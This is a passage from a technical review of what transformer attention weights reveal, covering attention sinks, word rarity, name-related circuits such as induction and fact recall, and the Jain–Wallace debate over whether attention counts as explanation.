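Yang and colleagues also blocked all attention to and from function words when testing the trained models. Accuracy fell in most versions, but the results varied between runs. Deleting the words lowered accuracy more, so their presence and position help even when their content is unavailable.

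### Steering attention towards function words

If a model benefits from function words, giving them more attention might help it further. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this by adding a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer.

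| Model | Result | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | no significant improvement | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | no significant improvement | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | worse, by up to 5 percentage points | 2 |
| OPT-1.3B | better at short distances, worse at long ones, close to zero overall | 5 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. In another experiment, they inserted commas between neighbouring content words, which roughly marks clause boundaries. This harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words, but they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

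The steering may have been weaker than intended. The paper reports that the largest constant, 2, raised attention to function tokens by 16 to 24 per cent, measured only at five places back. But adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so the increase would be this small only if function tokens already received about four-fifths of a head's attention. In OPT-1.3B, the figure before steering, 0.0113, also equals the paper's average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens.

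The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that more attention to common words helps, and it did not test rare ones. Adding the same constant to the rarest words in each text would allow a comparison.

### How one sink changes a correlation

A single sink can reverse the correlation between attention and rarity. In the invented example below, text A begins with a start marker, which is the sink. Text B has no marker, so the sink is its first word, "Antwerp". The rescaled columns omit the sink and show each other weight as a share of the remaining total.

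| Token | IDF | Weight in A | A rescaled | Weight in B | B rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start marker | 0 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| the | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.325 |
| left | 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.275 |
| crew | 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| storm | 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.175 |
| Antwerp | 4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 | – |
| **Pearson correlation with IDF** | | −0.39 | 1.00 | 0.64 | −1.00 |
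| **Rank correlation with IDF** | | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

In text A, the attention sink hides a perfect preference for rarer words. In text B, it makes a head that attends more to common words appear to favour rare ones. Rank correlation reduces this distortion but does not remove it.

Dangal and Shakya encountered a sink of this kind when they measured how attention declines with distance. In Llama-3.2-1B, attention fell by 87 per cent between 5 and 95 tokens back. At 100 tokens it was 3.7 times as high as at 5, because some of the measurements at that distance fell on the first token. They therefore excluded that distance.

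### Whether to exclude sinks

There is good reason to exclude start markers and separators. They are not words, so their weights cannot show whether a model attends to some words more than others. The experiments on GPT-2 and Llama also show that the first-token sink depends on position, so a test of word rarity should control for it as for any other effect of position. Clark and colleagues ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they tested which heads follow grammatical relations, and report that this hardly changed the accuracy of most heads.

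Excluding attention sinks can bias a test of whether rare words receive more attention. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that both receives very high attention and carries little information. Removing every such token takes out the common tokens with large weights but keeps the rare ones with large weights. Suppose a text has two common words with weights of 0.4 and 0.1 and two rare words with the same weights. The correlation between rarity and attention is 0. If a researcher removes the first common word as a sink, the correlation becomes 0.5.

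Sinks may also do more than absorb unused attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence, from models that process both images and text, that the sink carries information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. If so, a measure that excludes the sink misses part of what attention does.

Rescaling causes a further problem when a researcher averages over heads. Suppose head A gives a sink 0.99, "Antwerp" 0.008 and "the" 0.002, while head B gives "Antwerp" 0.4 and "the" 0.6. The average weight is higher for "the" (0.301) than for "Antwerp" (0.204). If the researcher rescales each head first, as Mutisya and Mugane do, "Antwerp" averages 0.6 and "the" 0.4. The result reverses because head A, which is nearly inactive, counts as much as head B. Averaging first and rescaling afterwards avoids this.

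In a fair test, researchers would choose which tokens to exclude before looking at the attention weights, using a criterion unrelated to word frequency. Special tokens and the first position can be excluded this way. Wong and colleagues' method would work for later sinks, since it looks for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the start marker's. Punctuation is harder to classify because full stops and commas are part of the text and sometimes change its meaning, so it is fairest to report the result with and without them. Kobayashi and colleagues excluded special tokens, full stops and commas together in their frequency test on BERT, so it is unclear how much of the resulting rise in the correlation came from removing the special tokens and how much from removing the punctuation.

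## Names, repeated words and unexpected words

Some attention heads give names large weights, but experiments that change the text or disable heads have traced several such cases to causes other than rarity. A head may attend to a name because another name occurs twice, because the word before the name has just recurred, or because the model has stored facts about the person. The expected effect of replacing a rare name with a common one in the same role depends on the cause. If rarity itself attracted attention, the weight on the name would fall.

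### Why GPT-2 attends to Mary

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. They filled 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, each a single token. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time.

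Three heads in the upper layers do most of the copying. At the final "to", they give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, about eight times the uniform share in a sentence of 14 tokens, and raise the probability of whatever name they attend to. The large weight on "Mary" depends on earlier steps that concern "John":

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it. Their output carries the information that the name has occurred before, and where.
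2. At the final "to", four other heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and collect this information.
3. The output of these four heads changes the queries of the copying heads, which then give less weight to "John" and more to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested the third step by replacing the signal from the four heads with one from a sentence that contained three unrelated names. The copying heads then gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

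They also tested whether the signal identifies the repeated name itself or its place in the sentence, by replacing the output of the four heads with their output on altered sentences. The table shows the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many such sentences.

| Name in the signal | Correct place in the signal | Wrong place in the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
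| a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The model kept 69 per cent of its preference for the correct answer when the signal contained a random name, but it preferred the wrong answer when the signal contained the right name and the wrong place. The repeated name's place therefore matters more than its identity, so its corpus frequency can have little effect.

GPT-2 makes more errors when "Mary" is repeated as well. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second mention of John, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent in the original sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. Corpus frequency does not explain the difference, because the extra mention does not change it for either name.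 TF-IDF does not explain the behaviour either, because it would rank "John" above "Mary" in the original sentence, where only "John" is repeated, if the two names had similar IDF.

The account is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three copying heads, the preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. In the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that most directly affected the answer attended to neither name. All the names were common, so the experiments cannot rule out that the copying heads also prefer rare names.

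### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified these heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raised that token's probability.

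The mechanism uses two heads. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also holds the information that "cat" came before it. The induction head then matches its query from the second "cat" with that information and attends to "sat". In the small models where Olsson and colleagues could trace the calculation, the identity of the attended token had little effect on its attention weight and mainly affected what the head passed on.

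An induction head can thus give a large weight to a rare name or a common verb. In the Mary and John sentence, GPT-2's induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". But induction can resemble a preference for rare words. Suppose that, in a text of 20 tokens, a head gives a score of 5 to each token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and 0 to every other token. If the current token is "Captain" and occurred once before, the name after it gets a weight of 0.89. If the current token is "the" and occurred four times before, each of the four words after it gets 0.24. The head would give larger weights to names that follow uncommon titles than to nouns that follow "the", although it never uses the frequency of the attended word.

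Splitting rare names into several tokens adds to this effect. When a two-token name recurs, its first token matches the first token of the earlier copy, and the head attends to the second token of that copy. This can't happen within a single-token name.

Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that match words more loosely. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head matched words across English, French and German. Another matched lines with the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, and gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the correct earlier positions. They disabled heads only in small models, so the evidence that induction heads matter in large ones is mostly correlational.

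### Looser matching in Claude Haiku 3.5

In the 2026 *HeadVis* study of a newer model, Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because both words end a line with the same vowel sound. Others matched opposites, such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of different lists. The rhyming head matched loosely, but it copied the line break as a literal induction head would.

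This makes it harder to rule out induction as the reason a head attends to a name. Removing every exact repetition from a text would stop literal matching, but the head could still attend to a name because the words before it resemble the current ones.

Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions. On varied text, it seemed to pick out whatever the model was about to mention, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. If so, it would attend to a name because the name is relevant to the next word. The researchers examined only a few examples and were not sure the head has a single role.

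Luger and colleagues got a clearer result from the head that responded to "Ivory Coast" in a text about Zambia. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The foreign city is distinctive within its sentence only because of its meaning. Its name could be more common than the others, as Paris would be in a list of little-known Belgian towns.

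### Heads that detect repeated words

Three of the four heads that Balogh had identified as detectors of repeated words in GPT-2 small passed the control for text length. On 761 Wikipedia passages, they gave earlier copies of a word 23 to 54 times as much attention as the comparison positions. They also responded to repeated nouns, verbs and adjectives, so they are not specific to names.

The three heads differ in how strictly they respond to exact repeats. When a synonym replaced the second copy of a word, one head gave the first word 29 per cent of the attention it gave for an exact repeat, while the others gave 8 and 1 per cent. In a further test of similar words, Balogh used target words of high, middle and low frequency but did not report the bands separately, so it is unclear whether the heads respond more strongly to repeats of rare words.

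Results for the fourth head conflict. Balogh rejected it as a detector of repeats and ranked it 50th of 144 heads on a test of attention to repeated tokens. Wang and colleagues had ranked it among the top three on a similar test, and it is one of the heads that attend from the second "John" to the first. Balogh's control may have been too strict, because it counted an error whenever a head gave the earlier text more than 0.1 of its attention when processing a new word. If that text included the first token, a head that used the token as an attention sink when it found no match would have failed, however well it detected repeats.

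Disabling the four heads together raised perplexity by 9.3 per cent on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0 per cent on sentences without them. The heads must therefore do something besides detecting repetition.

### Recalling facts about a name

When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it has to draw on something it learned in training. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 such prompts in each of two models, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

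The model first gathers information at the last token of the name. For "Mark Messier", an ice hockey player, the words most strongly represented there in layer 25 of GPT-2 included "Jr" and "era". By layer 35 they included "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". This information comes mainly from the feed-forward networks in the early layers. Disabling ten consecutive ones reduced the share of related words by about 88 per cent, while disabling attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Later, the last position of the prompt attends to the name, and attention heads extract the requested fact.

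To test the last step, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the name in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 and five of GPT-J. The probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Part of this drop came from blocking the first token of the text, which in many prompts belongs to the name. When the last position could still attend to that token, the drop was at most 40 per cent.

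The last token of the name mattered most. In GPT-2, blocking all the other tokens usually left the answer intact, while blocking the last one typically reduced the answer's probability by 50 to 100 per cent. For example, GPT-2 splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so attention to "nea" should matter most. That fragment is useful because its position has collected information about Mennea, however often the fragment itself appears in the corpus.

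Geva and colleagues also counted how often the attention output in at least one layer pointed most strongly to the final answer. In GPT-2, this happened for 68.2 per cent of prompts normally, 30.2 per cent with the name blocked, and none when the last position could attend only to the first token. So the first token can receive a large weight without supplying the fact.

Later studies found similar routes in other models, with some differences. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which covers prompts in several languages, reports that information about the subject reaches the last position in layers 10 to 20.

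The multilingual models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also passed on most of this information in their later layers. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward networks did at the last token of the name.

### Familiar names and obscure names

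If attention to a name serves to extract facts, heads should attend less to names about which the model has stored no facts. Geva and colleagues could not test this because they left out prompts the model answered incorrectly. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) included such prompts in *Attention Satisfies*, which tested three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on facts such as the birth years of basketball players.

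The name generally contributed more to the last position when the answer was correct, and the models were right more often about popular players. The attention weights on a name also predicted the player's popularity, measured by the number of sites linked from the Wikidata page, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on players left out of the fitting. Together with the results for correct answers, this correlation suggests that the heads involved in recall favour familiar names. Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on obscure names moves attention away from the subject, which fits this explanation. The correlation alone does not show that popular names receive more attention, because the prediction formula could give some heads negative coefficients.

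Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, provide stronger evidence because they changed the model's internal state without changing the name. In two Gemma 2 models, they found one feature that is active on known names and another that is active on unknown names. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Strengthening the feature for unknown names suppressed attention in the heads that normally move facts from the name to the end of the prompt.

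A name can be unfamiliar to a model even when all its words are common. The feature for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, and on the invented film title "20 Angry Men". The model has no facts to retrieve about either.

### Unexpected words and attention to themselves

*Attention-likelihood relationship in transformers* reports that words attend less to themselves when they are unexpected. The researchers replaced one word in each of 20,285 English sentences with a much less likely one and ran both versions through five BERT-type models. They averaged the heads in each layer and measured the attention weight from that word's position to itself.

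For each model, the paper's main table shows only the layer with the highest correlation between likelihood and self-attention in the altered sentences. The last column below comes from the full results in the appendix.

| Model | Layer shown (from 0) | Self-attention, original word | Self-attention, unlikely word | Correlation in altered sentences | Layers where self-attention rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
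| BERT | 9 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.64 | 7 of 12 |
| RoBERTa base | 11 | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.80 | 5 of 12 |
| RoBERTa large | 23 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.82 | 7 of 24 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 0.132 | 0.051 | 0.77 | 8 of 12 |
| DistilBERT | 4 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.69 | 2 of 6 |

The drop appears in the final layer of all five models. Results in the other layers are mixed. In BERT, self-attention rose in layers 2 to 8, and its average over all layers fell only from 0.061 to 0.060. The correlations are also much weaker in the original sentences. They are negative in eight of BERT's twelve layers, so more likely words tended to attend less to themselves.

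Even the high correlations are hard to interpret. RoBERTa base gave the original words an average probability of 0.94, which suggests that each word was left in the input when the model predicted it. If so, strong attention from a position to itself would make the word there easier to reproduce, and self-attention could be a cause of the high likelihood as well as an effect.

The paper also concludes that the attention a word loses spreads evenly over the rest of the sentence. Its evidence is that statistical tests found no difference in attention to the other words, with p-values of about 0.5, but finding no difference does not show that the spread is even.

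The study did not measure how much attention an unexpected word receives from other words, which is its main limitation as evidence about the rare-word hypothesis. A rare name could attend less to itself and still receive more attention from the rest of the text. Researchers who add up all the attention a name receives should therefore report its self-attention separately.

### Predictions for swapped names

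The table compares what each explanation predicts when a common name with the same number of tokens replaces every copy of a rare one.

| Explanation | Effect on attention to the name | A test that separates it from rarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rarity | falls | – |
| Copying the name that is not repeated | none | repeat the rare name and mention the common one once |
| Induction | none | change the word before the earlier copy of the name |
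| Detecting repeats | none | replace only one of two copies |
| Picking out the item that does not fit | none, if both names fit or neither does | put a famous foreign city among obscure local ones |
| Recalling facts | rises, if the model knows more about the new name | compare a famous person with an obscure one |
| Likelihood | self-attention rises in the final layer, if the new name is more expected | compare the same rare name in expected and unexpected places |

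The first test could use the Mary and John sentence with a rare single-token name in place of "John". The copying heads would attend to the rare name if rarity controlled them, but would still attend to "Mary" if they follow the mechanism that Wang and colleagues describe.

Fact recall is the only explanation in the table that predicts more attention to the common name from other positions, if the model has learned more about the person with that name. The results from Llama-2 and Gemma 2 support this prediction for the heads that extract facts. Swapping the names of two people about whom the model has learned equally much, or nothing, would remove this influence and test the effect of rarity more fairly.

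The position that attention comes from also helps to tell the explanations apart. A general preference for rare words should appear at many later positions. By contrast, the copying heads attend to "Mary" from the position where the model has to supply a name, heads that detect repeats attend from the second copy of a word, and fact recall depends on attention from the end of the prompt. Averaging over all positions would mix these effects. The test sentences should also be new to the model, because changing a distinctive word can disrupt its recall of a memorised passage, as the word replacements in GPT-Neo did.

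## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Even if attention followed distinctive words closely, a model's output might not depend on those words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, moved the attention of trained text classifiers to entirely different words and often got almost the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such experiments do not rule out attention as one explanation among several.

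Suppose a classifier labels a news story as politics and gives most of its attention to "boycott". This explanation is plausible because most readers would accept the word as the reason, but it is faithful only if the word actually led the model to its answer. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can be either one without the other. Rare, topical words look like good reasons, so a display of attention weights that highlights them may persuade readers regardless of what the model did with them. A display that highlights "the" will look wrong even if the model has stored the story's subject at that position.

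### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace mostly studied classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer then weights the words. They reasoned that weights that explain the output should agree with other measures of a word's importance. These measures included the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the output after deleting the word.

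They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on about 50 per cent. Ranges in the table cover the two classes of the task.

| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradient, no context |
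| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from simpler models that process each word separately, so a weight on a word's position applies only to that word. In the recurrent models, the vector at each position also reflects the surrounding words.

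A low τ can hide agreement about the words that matter. Suppose only 2 words in a 20-word review are important, and both measures put them first in the same order but rank the other 18 at random. The average τ is then 0.19. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but point out that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion. Those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

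### Moving attention without changing the output

If the weights explain the output, different weights should give a different output. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. Shuffling often changed the output little, and the search often found very different weights that met this limit.

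In one negative film review, the original attention weights emphasised "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was". The output was still 0.01 in both cases, on a scale where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

This can happen when the recurrent network has already spread information about "waste" across the text. In the invented example below, the output is the sum of each position's score multiplied by its weight.

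| Word | Original weight | Altered weight | Score without context | Score with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| what | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −3.0 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.9 |
| waste | 0.8 | 0.1 | −4 | −3.1 |

Without context, moving the attention changes the output from −3.2 to −0.4. With context, every position is about equally negative, and the output changes only from −3.07 to −3.00. The classifier still depends on the word "waste", but it no longer matters much which position the attention layer reads it from.

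The main exception was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When a classifier predicted that the patient was diabetic, moving its attention changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, so the prediction fails if attention misses them.

### Removing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. For example, removing the largest of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves 0.75 and 0.25. The figures below are for models whose final attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences.

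| Task | Decision changed without the largest weight | Decision changed without a random other weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics on Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Ratings on IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Ratings on Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Ratings on Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the largest attention weight changed the model's decision two to five times as often as removing a random one, so attention carries some information about importance. But removing the largest weight left at least 85 per cent of decisions unchanged, probably in part because the text is repetitive. Several sentences of a question about sport, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic.

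Serrano and Smith next removed attention weights one by one, from largest to smallest, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradient, which here measures how strongly the decision responds to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors included context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts.

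The number of words that had to be removed to change a model's decision depended heavily on how far information had spread between words before the attention layer. Word-level models that used a recurrent network to read the whole text often kept their decision until a large share of the words were removed. The decision changed much sooner in models where each word's vector drew only on the two words on either side, and sooner still where the vectors had no context. In the models without context, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better.

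### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with other measures convincing, but they objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any model would produce them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words and the output is a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result.

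Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a task of separating business news from world news. They dropped both tasks, reasoning that attention cannot explain a prediction that does not need it.

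Attention to distinctive words would seem most useful in these two tasks, because both are about topic. But a post about hockey probably contains many hockey words, and they can determine the average even when every word counts equally.

For the remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On film reviews, one of these models reached a difference of 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. A model can therefore learn to attend very differently and still predict equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, though they also found that Jain and Wallace's method exaggerates how easy it is to find such attention.

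A model can make the same prediction with very different attention weights. Whether this disqualifies attention as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. Several explanations of a prediction can be plausible, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that only human judges can assess plausibility. They accept that the differing weights are a real problem if the explanation must be faithful.

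The two experiments also test different things. A second model with different attention shows that the task can be done another way, but the first model may still have relied on the words it attended to. Jain and Wallace's shuffling is cruder, but it leaves the model unchanged. If a hundred random rearrangements of the weights hardly change the output, that output did not depend much on which positions had the large weights, even if the rearrangements are unlikely.

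### Attention to words that help with the task

Wiegreffe and Pinter also found good evidence that a classifier's attention falls on useful words. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and weights the words using another model's attention. They measured its performance by F1 score.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the recurrent model | Weights from a model trained to attend differently |
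| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The simple classifier performed better with the recurrent model's attention weights than with equal weights or its own weights. Since the simple classifier cannot use context, the recurrent model's large weights must have fallen on words that are informative by themselves.

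The last column helps reconcile the two sides of the debate. On film reviews, the model trained to attend differently predicted as well as the original, but its attention was a worse guide than equal weights. Its attention had apparently shifted to words that carry little information by themselves, and its recurrent network compensated. Ordinary training does lead attention to useful words, but the recurrent model can predict well without attending to them.

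Useful words need not be rare. In a film review, "waste" is fairly common but strongly signals a negative opinion, so if attention tracks usefulness, "waste" should receive more of it than an actor's surname, which may be very rare and reveal nothing about the reviewer's opinion. In the hospital notes, however, the words that reveal a diagnosis may be both useful and distinctive, so attention to them would look like a preference for high TF-IDF. This fits the theory of Tian and colleagues, in which attention grows on words tied to one outcome.

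None of these experiments compared attention with word frequency. A researcher could do so by grouping words by how strongly they predict the label, then correlating attention with IDF within each group. If the correlation disappeared, any extra attention to rare words would have come from how well they predict the label.

### Disagreement between measures in transformers

In transformers, low agreement between attention and other importance measures is weak evidence against attention as an explanation, because the other measures hardly agree with one another. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five attribution methods, which score each word's contribution to a prediction. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five classification datasets. They used attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers,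 to get one attention score per word.

| Measures compared in DistilBERT | Kendall's τ across the five data sets |
| --- | --- |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Two versions of SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 |

In the transformer, attention agreed with DeepLIFT better than LIME or Integrated Gradients did on every data set, and even two versions of SHAP barely agreed with each other. In a recurrent classifier, the attribution methods often agreed well with each other on single texts, and attention was the outlier. Jain and Wallace's comparison therefore counts against attention in their recurrent models, but equally low agreement in a transformer does not show that attention is worse than the alternatives.

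Some of the disagreement between methods is less serious than it looks. For one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average τ was only 0.01 because they ranked the other words differently.

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition. This check mainly tests plausibility. If a classifier has learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as a full stop, a faithful explanation will look wrong to the people checking it.

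### What attention leaves out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly how attention and two other kinds of explanation differ in a simple transformer. Their classifier has one attention layer and a linear output layer. With a single head, its output is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t$$

where α_t is the attention weight on token *t* from [CLS], and s_t is the score that the output layer gives to that token's value vector. A positive total means a positive review.

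Attention weights are always positive, while the scores can have either sign or be zero. Here is an invented example:

| Word | Attention weight | Score | Weight times score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| popular | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| but | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| questionable | 0.3 | −3.0 | −0.90 |

The total is −0.80, so the classifier classifies the text as negative. "Popular" has the largest weight, even though it pushes the total toward positive. Lopardo and colleagues saw something similar with a real classifier and the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Attention ranked "popular" first, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient measures did.

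The gradient with respect to a token's input vector is

$$\nabla_t f = \alpha_t \left[ (W^V)^\top w + \frac{s_t - f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(W^K)^\top q \right]$$

where w holds the weights of the output layer, q is the query at [CLS], and W^V and W^K are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the effect of changing what the token passes on. The second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets, which raises the output only if the token's score is above the current output. Both terms are multiplied by the attention weight, which explains why attention and gradients partly agree. But the gradient also takes account of the output layer, which attention weights ignore.

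LIME removes random sets of words from a text and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs. For long texts in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues proved that LIME gives token *t* a score of approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha'_t s'_t\right)$$

where the primed terms belong to the placeholder that replaces the word. A large attention weight therefore has no effect on the first term if the output layer ignores what the token passes on. Vector length in BERT can also offset a large weight, but a length has no sign, so it cannot show whether a word counts for or against an answer.

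The formula also shows that LIME's explanation depends on the choice of placeholder, because a word gets a score near zero if the placeholder would contribute as much as the word does. Despite this weakness, Lopardo and colleagues prefer LIME and gradients to attention weights. Their proofs cover only one layer, without residual connections or a nonlinear network after attention, so the formulas do not carry over directly to large models.

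### Why a late weight does not point to one word

In a deep transformer, a large attention weight in a late layer applies to a vector that already combines information from many words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the original word remains in each of BERT's vectors. They trained a linear map to reconstruct the input vector from each later vector, then looked for the nearest token in the same text. This recovered the right token 93 per cent of the time in the last layer.

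The word at each position can therefore still be identified from its vector, but this doesn't show that the vector contains little else. Brunner and colleagues found, using gradients, that a word's own share of its vector falls with every layer, though it usually remains the largest single share. If a word accounts for 20 per cent of its vector and 40 other words account for 2 per cent each, the word is by far the largest contributor, but 80 per cent of the vector comes from other words. An attention head in a late layer that attends to "Antwerp" could therefore be using the name or information from the rest of the sentence that is stored at that position.

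Most of the added information came from nearby words, so a large attention weight in a late layer is better evidence about a phrase or its surroundings than about one word.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output does not determine its weights in long texts. For example, if three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 give an output of 2, but so do 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. In general, if a text has n tokens and each token's value has d entries, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. In BERT, d is 64, so a text of 128 tokens allows at least 63.

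This means that part of a pattern of weights may have no effect, even though the weights themselves can be read off exactly. Brunner and colleagues remove this part mathematically and call the rest effective attention. Removing it eliminates the peak of attention on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers, which fits the idea that heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing to add. But effective attention can be negative, so its values are not each token's share of a total. In texts shorter than 64 tokens, it is generally the same as ordinary attention.

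### Explaining why a head attends

A weight does not show which property of a word attracted the attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by splitting attention scores into parts. They use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at the attending and the attended position as sums of features. Because the score multiplies the two vectors together, it becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features:

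$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j x_i^\top W^{QK} y_j$$

Here x_i are the parts of the attending vector, y_j are the parts of the attended vector, and W^QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The sums also include a constant bias and whatever the features do not capture.

One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Several terms direct attention to "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the end of the prompt matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The constant bias also matches features for names in general, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of context.

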